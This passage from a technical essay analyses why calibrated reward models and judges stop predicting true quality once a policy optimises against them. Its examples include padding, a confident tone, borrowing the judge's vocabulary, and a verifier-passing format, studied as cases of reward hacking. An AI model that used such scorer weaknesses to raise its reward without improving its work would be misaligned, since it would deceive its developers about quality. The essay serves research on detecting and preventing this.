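Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. Every answer to an easy prompt is worth 0.8 and scores 1 or 2 with equal probability. Every answer to a hard prompt is worth 0.2 and scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. The score helps distinguish easy prompts from hard ones, but it doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. The pooled curve is f(0) = 0.2, f(1) = 0.5 and f(2) = 0.8, with f(1) at 0.5 because half the answers that score 1 are to easy prompts and half are to hard ones. The curve is perfectly calibrated, and its average over all answers equals the true average of 0.5.

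If we now pick the top-scoring answer to each prompt, easy prompts get answers that score 2 and hard prompts get answers that score 1. The curve maps these scores to 0.8 and 0.5, so the predicted average rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The true average is still 0.50, because all answers to a given prompt are equally good.

Within each prompt, selection depended only on the score, but across prompts it also depended on which prompt was being answered. It discarded the answers that scored 1 on easy prompts and doubled the frequency of those that scored 1 on hard prompts. Half the answers scoring 1 used to come from easy prompts. Now they all come from hard ones, so their average worth has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2. A KL penalty causes the same problem, because the tilt's normalising constant Z differs from prompt to prompt. The pooled curve could stay accurate only if the optimiser were free to choose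 its prompts. If it answered only when it could score 2, for example, its answers would be worth 0.8, as the curve predicts, but normally the user chooses the prompt.

True reward can also fall. Suppose answers to easy prompts are worth 0.9 if they score 1 and 0.7 if they score 2, and answers to hard prompts are worth 0.3 if they score 0 and 0.1 if they score 1. Within every prompt, the higher-scoring answer is worse. But the pooled curve still rises, from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, because easy prompts have both higher scores and better answers. Picking the higher-scoring answer to each prompt raises the average predicted reward from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the average true reward from 0.5 to 0.4.

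Landesberg's data suggest that much of the apparent accuracy of real judges comes from differences between prompts. He compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores for four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The correlation between the two was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the judge's favourite among the four answers captured 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice. The formula for normally distributed scores would give 27%. He attributes the shortfall mainly to ties, because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and scored both answers the same in two thirds of the pairs.

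Landesberg also applied isotonic calibration to five judges. On average, their overall correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23%, while the share of the gain captured fell by 0.3 percentage points. So calibration improved the figure that developers usually look at but had almost no effect on which answers won. Selection by these judges still beat choosing at random, so he measured a missed gain rather than damage. He ran no training, and most of his candidates came from different models or system prompts. In a pilot that sampled repeatedly from one model, as people normally do in best-of-n, the overall correlation was 0.70 and the share captured was 2.2%, but the pilot had only 24 prompts.

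A developer can fairly easily fix the prediction for the average over prompts by replacing each score with its percentile among the base policy's answers to the same prompt, then fitting the pooled curve to the percentiles. If there are no ties, best-of-n gives an answer at percentile q (on a scale from 0 to 1) the weight n·qⁿ⁻¹, whatever the prompt. Best-of-n is then score-only across prompts too, so the pooled curve predicts the average true reward exactly. In the example where scores carried no information about the answers, the upper and lower halves both have an average true reward of 0.5, so the curve is flat and predicts no gain. In the example where selection did harm, the lower half averages 0.6 and the upper half 0.4, so the curve falls and the developer can see that they shouldn't select on this score.

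Computing percentiles takes many scored answers per prompt, but the cheap judge does the scoring, and the expert may need to label only one or two of the answers. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, also converts scores to percentiles before using true-reward labels to choose n. The guarantee covers only the average across prompts, so selecting on percentiles can still make the answers to some prompts worse if it improves others more.

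### Training a network

For each prompt, the exponential tilt reweights responses using only their scores. This doesn't establish that a model trained with a KL penalty against a calibrated reward is safe, because training may not produce the tilt exactly. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) explicitly make the simplifying assumption that it does.

A real network doesn't act only through the score, because an update that favours one answer also favours answers with similar features, whatever they score. This is how padding grew faster than quality in the earlier example, even though the exact tilt would have improved the answers. Training also ends after a finite number of updates, so the network may not reach the exact tilt, and it may not be able to represent it at all.

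The resulting error has a simple form. Let ρ(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) be the factor by which training has changed an output's probability. The average residual under the new policy is the average of ρ times the residual under the old one, and the residual averages zero at each score, so

E_π[V] − E_π[f(U)] = E₀[Cov₀(ρ(Y), V − f(U) | U)]

This corresponds to the missing term in the gradient, but applies to a change of any size. In the earlier table, four answers scored 5 and were worth 4, 7, 8 and 9. If training doubles the probability of the one worth 4, never produces the one worth 9, and leaves everything else alone, the scores are distributed exactly as before and the calibrated proxy doesn't change. But the average worth of answers scoring 5 falls from 7 to 5.75, and since they are a fifth of all answers, true reward falls by 0.25.

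A developer can check for this without labels. Under the exact tilt, log π(y) − log π₀(y) equals β·f(U(y)) − log Z, so this difference is the same for all answers to a prompt that share a score. The developer can sample answers from the base policy, compute both log-probabilities from the language models, and measure how much the difference varies among answers with the same prompt and score. If it hardly varies, the training acted almost only through the score and the curve should hold. If it varies a lot, the training favoured some answers over others with the same score, and only labels can show whether it favoured the worse ones. Long answers will almost always show some variation, because small changes accumulate over hundreds of words.

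A KL penalty does limit the damage, though not by much. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a bound on how far the gap between proxy and true reward can move from its starting value. Calibration makes the starting value zero, so the bound becomes

|E_π[V] − E_π[f(U)]| ≤ M·√(D(π ‖ π₀)/2)

where M is the width of the range in which the residual lies. If rewards run from 0 to 1, M can be as large as 2. A divergence of 0.02 then limits the gap to 0.2, and at a divergence of 0.5 the limit is 1, which was never in doubt. Best-of-16 can have a divergence of about 1.8, well past the point where the bound says anything, and its gap for a single prompt with an exact f is still zero. How far the policy has moved is a poor guide to whether the curve still holds, compared with whether it moved only through the score.

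Without a KL penalty, even the ideal solution offers no protection. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino note that as β grows, the tilt approaches plain maximisation of the reward over the outputs that the base policy can produce. Among outputs that tie for the highest f, the tilt keeps the base policy's proportions. Unregularised training need not keep them, because any policy that produces only top-scoring outputs is equally good by its objective, including one that always gives the worst of those outputs. The policy it reaches depends on the starting point, the architecture and the optimiser.

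When a model is fine-tuned on best-of-n winners, the selection step acts only through the score, but the training step does not. The calibrated proxy therefore correctly predicts the winners' average true reward. The trained model, however, learns whatever features the winners share, so its own outputs may be better or worse than the proxy predicts.

### Answers written for the scorer

Reweighting changes only how often each of the base policy's outputs appears, but an optimiser can also change the outputs themselves. Suppose it edits every answer that scored 3 in the earlier table until the judge gives that answer a 5, without improving it. The calibrated proxy then values those answers at 7, although they are still worth 5 on average.

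Suppose the developer in the best-of-16 example replaces the 16 independent answers with 16 rewordings of one answer, written by a model. The rewordings are all equally good, but each gets fresh noise from the judge, so the top score exceeds the answer's true reward by 1.77 on average. If the answer is an average one, its true reward is 0, but the curve u/2 predicts an average of 0.88 for the winner. The curve fails even though the judge, the number of candidates and the selection rule are the same as before. It was fitted to outputs whose scores differed partly because their quality differed, and here the scores differ only because of noise. Scoring the same answer 16 times with a noisy judge and keeping the highest score would produce the same error.

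Prompt optimisation rewrites outputs on a larger scale. A search process proposes changes to a model's instructions, and a judge scores the results. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system for identifying defects. One change to the prompt, which introduced the judge's preferred vocabulary, raised the share of the model's explanations that passed the judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

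Calibrating that judge beforehand would not have helped. Suppose that, under the old prompt, work whose explanation passed was worth 0.3 more on average than work whose explanation failed. A perfectly calibrated pass mark would have predicted a gain of 0.3 × (0.800 − 0.231), or about 0.17, but precision showed no gain. Using the judge's vocabulary may have been a sign that the model understood the defect under the old prompt, but after the change it was a sign that the model had followed an instruction to use those words.

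People can read a prompt, so someone reviewing this change might have spotted the borrowed vocabulary. But limiting the size of the edits would not have made the search score-only. As the same paper notes, a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially while a long addition does little, so a cap on edit size doesn't limit how much the model's outputs change. The paper also gives no general ranking of selection, training and prompting by danger, because the harm depends on where the scorer's errors lie and which of them a method can reach. The table shows only whether each procedure leaves the mix of outputs at a given score unchanged.

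| Procedure | Score-only? | When the calibrated proxy still predicts true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, including the soft and Poisson versions | Yes, within each prompt | The candidates are independent draws from the policy whose outputs were labelled, and the curve is exact for that prompt. A pooled curve on within-prompt percentiles is enough for best-of-n's average over prompts. |
| KL-regularised training | The exact solution is, within each prompt. The trained network generally isn't. | The change in log-probability hardly varies among answers to a prompt that share a score, or its variation is unrelated to the residual. |
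| Unregularised training | No | Only if the residual happens to be unrelated to whatever the network learns to favour, or if mean sufficiency holds. |
| Prompt search, and revising answers to suit the judge | No | Only if the new outputs at each score are worth as much on average as the old ones, which takes new labels to establish. |

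## Choose what to condition on

A trained network can favour padded answers over better ones with the same score, and a curve fitted to the score alone doesn't register the difference. An obvious response is to fit the curve to more than the score. Write W for everything the curve takes into account, so that the calibrated proxy becomes

f(w) = E[V | W = w]

The argument about score-only optimisers also holds with W in place of U, so f(W) predicts the true reward of any policy that changes an output's probability only according to W. If W includes length, for example, the prediction stays correct under an optimiser that favours long answers as well as high scores.

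Conditioning on a more detailed W requires more labels. Suppose labels for outputs with the same W have a standard deviation of 2 on a ten-point scale, and the developer wants each average to have a standard error of 0.2. That takes (2/0.2)² = 100 labels per average. Calibrating a judge with five possible scores then takes 500 labels, and splitting the answers into three length bands raises this to 1,500. Adding ten yes-or-no features produces 5 × 3 × 1,024 = 15,360 combinations, which require over 1.5 million labels.

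| What f conditions on | When f predicts the optimised policy's true reward | Labels in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The score | The optimiser acts only through the score, or mean sufficiency holds | 500 |
| The score and length | The optimiser acts only through score and length, or nothing else helps to predict true reward | 1,500 |
| The score and a rich class of features | The residual is uncorrelated with every reweighting the optimiser might produce | Over 1.5 million for separate averages, but far fewer if f only has to remove correlations |
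| The whole output | The fitted function is right on the outputs the optimised policy writes | No fixed number, because it depends on how well the function generalises |

Conditioning on the whole output amounts to learning the true reward. Almost every long answer is unique, so we can't average over repeats, and a neural network has to generalise from labelled answers. The original reward model was already an attempt to do this. Retraining it on trusted labels may well improve it, but the result is still a proxy with its own errors.

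### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate index

Medical statisticians met this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. A trial that counts deaths can take years, so researchers use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome. In cancer studies, for instance, tumour size can stand in for mortality. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when this is legitimate. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states it, once we know the surrogate S and the patient's characteristics X before treatment, knowing the treatment A must not help to predict the outcome Y:

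A ⊥ Y | S, X

For a reward model, the treatment is the choice of policy, the surrogate is the score, the outcome is the true reward and X is the prompt. We only need averages, so the criterion requires that answers to the same prompt with the same score have the same average true reward, whichever policy wrote them.

If we want this for every possible policy, we again need mean sufficiency. A policy might always give the same answer y to a prompt. Its average true reward at that answer's score is V(y), so the criterion requires V(y) = f(U(y)). The same argument applies to every other answer. A developer who knows something about how the optimiser will behave can rely on a weaker condition.

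*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) made Prentice's criterion more plausible by combining several short-term outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome. In a California job-training programme, employment rates from the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) uses the same kind of index to decide which customers to offer price discounts, as well as to forecast outcomes. This assumes that discounts affect long-term retention and revenue only through things the company observes early, such as how much content customers consume.

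The surrogate index needs a second assumption, comparability, which is that the relation between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in the historical data as in the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both assumptions as forms of invariance, the first across treatments and comparability across datasets. When the labelled data are the base policy's own outputs, comparability holds automatically for that policy. The harder requirement is that the relation still holds after the policy changes, which is Prentice's criterion again.

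Adding more surrogates solves only part of this problem. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways the criterion can fail. The treatment may affect the outcome without going through the surrogates, which becomes less likely as we include more of them. The criterion can also fail if a hidden variable affects both the surrogates and the outcome, even when the surrogates carry the treatment's whole effect.

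In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, difficulty was such a common cause. A developer can address this more easily than an economist can, because the developer can condition on the prompt. The other failure can also be prevented for language models. A policy affects the reader only through the text it writes, so conditioning on the prompt and the whole output always satisfies Prentice's criterion.

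### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It occurs in the padding example, where the calibrated proxy rose by 1.25 while true reward fell by 1.

In the best-known medical case, drugs that improved a surrogate increased deaths. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die. Encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and doctors prescribed them in the belief that this would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by randomising patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug, so the treatment was known to improve the surrogate. According to the 1991 report on the two drugs, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo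 (3.5%). Arrhythmia caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

Extra beats did correlate with death. But suppressing them with a drug doesn't make a high-risk patient equivalent to one who never had them, and the drug can affect the heart in ways that the count of extra beats misses. If doctors had followed ten times as many untreated patients, they could have drawn the curve of risk against extra beats very precisely, but it would still have been wrong for treated patients. Likewise, more labels on the base policy's outputs make f more precise at each score, but no more likely to hold for a policy that reaches high scores in a new way.

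### Testing mean sufficiency

Mean sufficiency concerns outputs that the developer can already sample and label, so the developer can test it before any optimisation. The simplest test is to measure the correlation between the residual and a feature that might matter, such as length, using labels that were not used to fit f. In the padding example, the correlation between the residual and padding is −0.71, which a few dozen labels would be enough to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a weaker correlation at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 200 labels if the correlation is 0.2 and about 800 if it is 0.1.

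Passing this test clears only the features that someone thought to try. Labelling each output twice gives a test that needs no list of features. Let V₁ and V₂ be two labels of the same output whose errors are independent of each other. Each label is the true reward plus an error that averages zero, so the errors drop out of the average product:

E[(V₁ − f(U))·(V₂ − f(U))] = E[(V − f(U))²]

The right-hand side is the variance of the residual after removing labelling noise, and it is zero only if mean sufficiency holds. In the padding example it is 1.125, out of a total variance in true reward of 1.25, so the score leaves 90% of that variance unexplained.

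Most reward models would probably fail this test, since one number can hardly capture everything that makes an answer good. Measuring the size of the failure is therefore more informative than just checking for one. If ρ is the factor by which optimisation changes each output's probability, as before, the gap between the calibrated proxy and the true reward can't exceed the standard deviation of the residual times the standard deviation of ρ. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a residual with a standard deviation of 0.02 leaves little to exploit unless the policy changes a lot. A standard deviation of 0.3 leaves room for much more, and the developer then has to find out what the residual depends on.

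### Conditioning on length

Length is the natural feature to try first. In the padding example, where V = q − 0.5l and U = q + l, the score and the padding together determine the quality, so

f(u, l) = E[V | U = u, l] = u − 1.5l = V

The residual disappears and the gradient becomes exactly right. Fitting this curve takes expert labels at different lengths as well as different scores.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct for length without any expert labels. They assume that a reward model's score is the sum of a sound score and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias as the average score of answers of similar length, using a smooth local regression, and subtract it:

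corrected score = U − E[U | length]

This is "calibration" in a different sense from the one used here, because the result is not an estimate of V. It also assumes that longer answers are on average neither better nor worse than shorter ones, so that the difference in true quality between two answers averages zero whatever their lengths. No amount of scored data can test this assumption.

This assumption is false in the padding example, because padding makes answers worse, but the correction still helps. The average score at padding l is l, so the corrected score is q. Its gradient is (1, 0), which is 27° from the true gradient of (1, −0.5), compared with 72° for the curve fitted to the score alone. When padding is twice as easy to learn, the correction reduces the angle from 108° to 45°, so a small step improves the answers instead of making them worse. If the extra length were useful, with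 V = q + 0.5l, the raw score's gradient would be only 18° from the true one, and the correction would increase the angle to 27° by discarding a real sign of quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments in which two ways of reducing the length correlation also reduced accuracy at predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

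Huang and colleagues report mostly good results. They tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model prefers the better of two answers. The best version of their method raised the average benchmark score by 3.11 points, and no model lost much more than one point. The average strength of the correlation between reward and answer length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

They also trained two language models with two reward models each. The reward model scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair for direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The main measure was a length-adjusted win rate judged by GPT-4. In one of the four combinations, based on Llama 3 8B, the win rate was 23.9% before training, 41.8% after training on the original scores and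 51.4% after training on the corrected ones. Subtracting a fixed amount per character from the scores instead did nearly as well, at 50.0%. Across all four combinations, the correction raised the win rate by about 7 to 10 points.

All these training runs reduced the average on eight standard benchmarks. In the worst case, the average fell from 63.7 to 55.3 with the original scores and to 58.3 with the corrected ones. The correction prevented part of the damage but left the other problems with the training signal in place.

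Lamparth and colleagues tested the same correction with best-of-64. Five reward models, with and without the correction, chose among answers written by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. On 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length over all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and the average strength within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For three of the four newer reward models, the correlation within prompts was stronger after correction, and shorter answers tended to score higher. On maths problems, it became stronger for all four, and longer answers tended to score higher.

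The effect on the chosen answers was small and mixed. On AlpacaEval, the corrected selection's win rate against uncorrected selection was clearly below 50% for two of the five reward models (48.7% and 48.2%), slightly above it for two others, and level for the fifth. On the maths problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for one model and changed by less than a percentage point for the others. These results are too uneven to call the correction harmful in general, but a developer relying on the near-zero overall correlation would have expected it to succeed everywhere.

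A rival method estimates the length effect by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt. It reduced the within-prompt correlation for all five models on AlpacaEval and won more than half of the comparisons for four of them. The two methods differ in other ways, but the result fits the earlier lesson about pooled curves that the correction should be estimated within prompts when the optimiser compares answers within a prompt.

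### When the bias moves elsewhere

Correcting one feature can leave an incentive to exploit another. Suppose the judge in the padding example also likes a confident tone, c, which makes answers slightly misleading. All three traits are independent standard normals, with

V = q − 0.5l − 0.5c, U = q + l + c

The covariance between V and U is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the curve fitted to the score alone is flat. It gives the optimiser no incentive at all. Now the developer labels answers of different lengths and conditions on padding as well:

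f(u, l) = 0.25u − 0.75l = 0.25q − 0.5l + 0.25c

This curve is perfectly calibrated at every combination of score and padding, and it penalises padding by exactly the right amount. But unlike the flat curve, it rewards a confident tone, because among answers of equal length a high score can come from either quality or tone.

If confidence is three times as responsive to training as the other traits, a step of size 1 along the calibrated gradient changes mean quality by 0.25, mean padding by −0.5 and mean confidence by 2.25. The calibrated proxy rises by 0.875 and true reward falls by 0.625. This proxy predicts true reward more accurately than the flat one on the base policy's outputs, but training on it lowers true reward, which training on the flat one would not do.

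Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Their experiment with a length penalty, which left a model overconfident and less accurate, used three strengths of penalty with four training runs each. The strongest had these effects, compared with training without a penalty:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
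| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |
| Chance of stating more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 62% |

The 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%, so the fall is clear but its size is uncertain. With the weaker penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the limit of what four runs could detect. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which adds words and tends to get lower scores from reward models anyway. They did not test whether the reward model's bias towards confidence caused the change.

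A length penalty might also favour telling people what they want to hear, though the evidence is only correlational. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for differences between models and prompts.

Their proof that no fixed audit set can detect such a substitution uses a similar toy model. Each answer has three features, which we can read as length, confidence and quality. The proxy adds all three, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length from the sum. Under the exponential tilt, the correction changes true reward in proportion to the covariance between length and quality in the base policy's outputs, raising it if the covariance is negative and lowering it if positive. The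 covariance between length and confidence affects average confidence in the same way. All three features are independent in the audit set, so every metric computed on it is the same for all these base policies.

This proof depends on the audit set differing from the base policy's outputs, as the usual reward-model benchmarks do. Lamparth and colleagues point out that if the calibration set is instead drawn from the base policy and β is known, a developer can reweight the labelled answers to estimate what the exponential tilt would do. The estimate applies only to the exact tilt, and it becomes unreliable when the tilt concentrates on answers that the base policy rarely writes.

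### Multicalibration

If we name features one at a time, the optimiser can still exploit one we haven't named. Multicalibration instead requires the residual to be uncorrelated with every function in a whole class. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it as a fairness condition, to protect groups of people from predictions that are right on average but wrong for them.

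Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, apply it to moving conclusions from one population to another, such as from the patients of one hospital to those of the next. The usual method reweights the labelled patients to resemble the new population, and has to estimate new weights for each hospital. Kim and colleagues instead fit one predictor f on the labelled data so that, for every function c in a chosen class,

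|E₀[c(Y)·(V − f(Y))]| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance, and f(Y) here can depend on anything about the output. They call a predictor universally adaptable if, for every target population, its error is at most slightly larger than that of the best reweighting in the class.

For a language model, the weight that turns the base policy into a new policy π is again the probability ratio ρ. The proof that calibration transports to π takes one line:

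E_π[V − f(Y)] = E₀[ρ(Y)·(V − f(Y))] = 0 whenever the residual is uncorrelated with ρ and averages zero under π₀

With a tolerance of α, the gap is at most α. If ρ isn't in the class but differs from some member of it by d on average, the gap is at most α + M·d, where M is the largest possible size of the residual. The argument requires the true reward of a given answer to a given prompt to be the same whichever model wrote it, which holds when a fixed judge sees only the text.

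The score-only guarantee is the special case where the class contains every function of the score. Also conditioning on length expands the class to include every function of both score and length.

A sufficiently broad class also gets the direction of training right. Suppose the class contains the ratios of all policies that a model's parameters θ can produce near the current one, and α is zero. Then the average residual is zero at every nearby θ, so its derivative, which is the missing term in the gradient, is also zero. Refitting f at each step in the padding example failed because each new curve was right only for its own policy, whereas here one fixed f is right for all the nearby policies.

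Kim and colleagues build such a predictor with an algorithm that repeatedly looks for a function in the class that still correlates with the residual and adjusts f to remove the correlation. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* proves that for a collection of sufficiently large groups, the resulting predictor need only be slightly more complicated than a description of the groups. The number of labels needed is also manageable if the class is small. By a standard bound, checking a thousand functions to a given accuracy takes only about 75% more labels than checking ten, provided the functions have the same range. Large probability ratios increase the number of labels much faster.

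The optimised policy depends on f, so each correction to f changes the ratio that the residual has to be uncorrelated with. Hospitals don't have this problem, because the patients at the next hospital stay the same when an analyst improves the predictor. Kim and colleagues' condition, the weaker form of multicalibration (often called multiaccuracy), doesn't solve the problem. The earlier least-squares reward met the condition for the features in its fit, yet answers that it scored at 3 were worth only 2.38. The stronger form also requires the residual to average zero at each value of f. For a single prompt, the exponential tilt's ratio is exp(β·f)/Z, which is a function of f, so the stronger form covers it whatever f is. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that a multicalibrated predictor can remain approximately multicalibrated after the population changes, with an error that depends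 on how well the class approximates the true ratio.

### Can anyone write down the class for a language model?

For selection methods the answer is yes, because the ratio depends only on the score within each prompt. For a policy that adjusts a list of features φ, the ratio has the form exp(λ·φ(y))/Z, so the answer is also yes if the list is short enough for a developer to check a grid of values of λ.

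A fine-tuned network is much harder to handle. The log of its ratio is a sum over the tokens of the answer, and every term depends on all the weights that training can change. We could formally define the class as one function for each setting of the weights, but that would be too strong a requirement, because a flexible network can come close to always giving the same answer to a prompt. Covering every such policy means learning the true reward, as with Prentice's criterion.

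Restricting attention to small updates helps somewhat, but the class of functions can still be very large. If the parameters change by a small amount δ, the ratio is approximately 1 + δ·s, where s is the gradient of the log-probability, so the class needs one function for each parameter. Even the small add-on matrices that developers often train in place of a full model can contain tens of millions of parameters. A least-squares fit with that many inputs can usually reproduce a few thousand labels exactly, and the absence of a residual on those labels then gives no information about new answers.

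A developer can choose a class based on the directions that training tends to take. To do this, they can run several short pilot trainings, use the models' log-probabilities to compute each pilot's ratio on the labelled base-policy outputs, and add these ratios to the class. This requires more computation but no new labels. It covers only changes similar to those in the pilots, and the pilots have to use the corrected reward. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, training without the length penalty left the model's confidence unchanged, so pilots run on the original reward would not have shown that confidence belonged in the class.

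## Check what kind of noise is left

Scores and trusted labels will still disagree about individual outputs, whatever f conditions on. Some of this noise only slows training down, but the optimiser can exploit some of it. The effect depends on whether the error changes each time the judge scores the same output, and whether a model can learn to predict it.

### Fresh noise and frozen error

Suppose a judge gives output Y the score r(Y) + ε, where ε is fresh noise. The judge draws a new value each time, and for any given output these values average zero. An LLM judge that samples its verdicts behaves partly like this, as do human raters with good and bad days. The noise adds nothing to the expected policy gradient:

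E[ε·s] = E[E[ε | Y]·s] = 0

The policy writes its answer before the judge's noise is drawn, so it can't favour answers that will get lucky scores. The noise does make the gradient estimate less precise, and if it has the same variance as the reward, the trainer needs roughly twice as many samples. Best-of-n picks an answer after the scores are drawn, so it does favour lucky ones, but the calibration curve already includes this effect, as in the best-of-16 example.

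A reward model is usually a neural network with fixed weights, so scoring the same text again gives the same error. This frozen error is a function of the output, e(Y), and its contribution to the gradient, E[e(Y)·s], is usually not zero. If the model overrates a phrase by one point, it does so in every sample that contains the phrase, and collecting more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong gradient.

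Scoring each output twice lets you measure the fresh noise, which changes each time an output is scored. Its variance is half the average squared difference between the two scores. If that is 0.3 out of a total score variance of 1, the other 0.7 comes from true quality and frozen error, neither of which changes between scorings. You need labels to separate true quality from frozen error.

Frozen error does harm only if the optimiser can find it. Suppose a judge's error is set by a hash function, which turns any text into an apparently random number. The same text always gets the same error, but changing one comma gives an unrelated error, so a network can't learn a style that the judge reliably overrates. A search that submits thousands of small variations of one answer could still find a version that the judge overrates. A judge that overrates confident answers is much more dangerous, because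 a network can learn to sound confident everywhere.

### Yes/no verifiers

Errors can also depend on the true reward itself. The simplest case is a verifier that passes or fails each output, such as a set of unit tests. Let V be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and let R be 1 if the verifier passes it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that pass, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs that pass. If every correct output has the same chance of passing, and every incorrect output has the same chance too, then

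E[R | Y] = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·V

When we multiply by s and average, the constant FPR drops out because s averages zero:

E[R·s] = (TPR − FPR)·E[V·s]

A verifier that passes 90% of correct outputs (TPR) and 20% of incorrect ones (FPR) therefore gives a gradient in exactly the right direction, with 0.7 times the full length. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this and uses it to correct the reward, replacing R with (R − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). In this example, a pass earns 1.14 and a fail earns −0.29, so correct outputs earn 1 on average and incorrect ones 0.

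If half the base policy's outputs are correct, calibration instead scores a pass at 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 and a fail at 0.05/0.45 = 0.11. The calibrated gradient is only 0.495 times the true one, so the calibrated proxy understates progress. If training made every output correct, the proxy would average 0.75 instead of 1. Calibration depends on the share of outputs that were correct when the judge labelled them, whereas Cai and colleagues' correction depends only on the error rates, so it stays right as the policy improves if those rates stay constant. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel both adjustments, so Cai and colleagues leave that step out.

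Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the error rates are constant in *Rate or Fate?*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems, randomly flipping the verdicts of a test suite they treated as correct. The results are averages over five runs of 1,410 steps each.

| FPR | TPR | TPR − FPR | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | about 12.8% |
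| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Training with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 achieved nearly three quarters of the gain from clean verdicts. Rad and colleagues argue that this kind of noise changes the rate of learning but not the final result, as long as TPR exceeds FPR. They acknowledge that their runs were too short to confirm that noisy and clean training reach the same result.

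The two verifiers with a TPR − FPR of 0.3 did not do equally well. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, learning speed is proportional to (TPR − FPR)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. If every problem started at the average success rate of 12.8%, σ would be 0.19 for the verifier that missed correct programs and 0.44 for the one that passed incorrect programs, so learning would start about 2.3 times as fast with the first. When most answers are wrong, false positives can far outnumber the real successes.

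The collapse in the last row is larger than expected from a difference of −0.1. Rad and colleagues point out that as the answers got worse, they may also have grown long enough to hit the length limit. Cut-off answers earned zero even if they were on the way to being correct, which would have made the verdicts still more misleading.

### One format that always passes

Now suppose the error rate varies among incorrect answers. Of every 100 base-policy answers, 50 are correct, and each of these passes with probability 0.9. Another 5 are wrong but use a format that always passes. The remaining 45 are wrong and each passes with probability 1/9. In total, 10 of the 50 wrong answers pass, so TPR is still 0.9 and FPR is still 0.2.

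The table shows what happens under the exponential tilt by the chance of passing.

| β | Pass rate | Correct | Wrong, special format | Other wrong answers | TPR − FPR on these outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 80% | 76% | 9% | 14% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 90% | 85% | 14% | 1% | −0.02 |
| 10 | 92% | 79% | 21% | 0% | −0.10 |
| 23 | 95% | 50% | 50% | 0% | −0.10 |
| 40 | 98% | 15% | 85% | 0% | −0.10 |

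The pass rate keeps rising, but the share of correct answers peaks near β = 5, falls back to 50% by β = 23, and then approaches zero. At first, optimisation mostly replaces ordinary wrong answers with correct ones. Once those are gone, the only way to pass more often is to use the special format.

The share of correct answers, v, peaks when TPR equals FPR on the current policy's outputs, because v changes with β at the rate v(1 − v)(TPR − FPR). A developer who measured TPR − FPR only once, before training, would have found a reassuring 0.70. Calibrating the verdict doesn't help, because f is 0.82 for every pass, whatever its format. It does help to condition on the format, since f is then zero for passes in that format.

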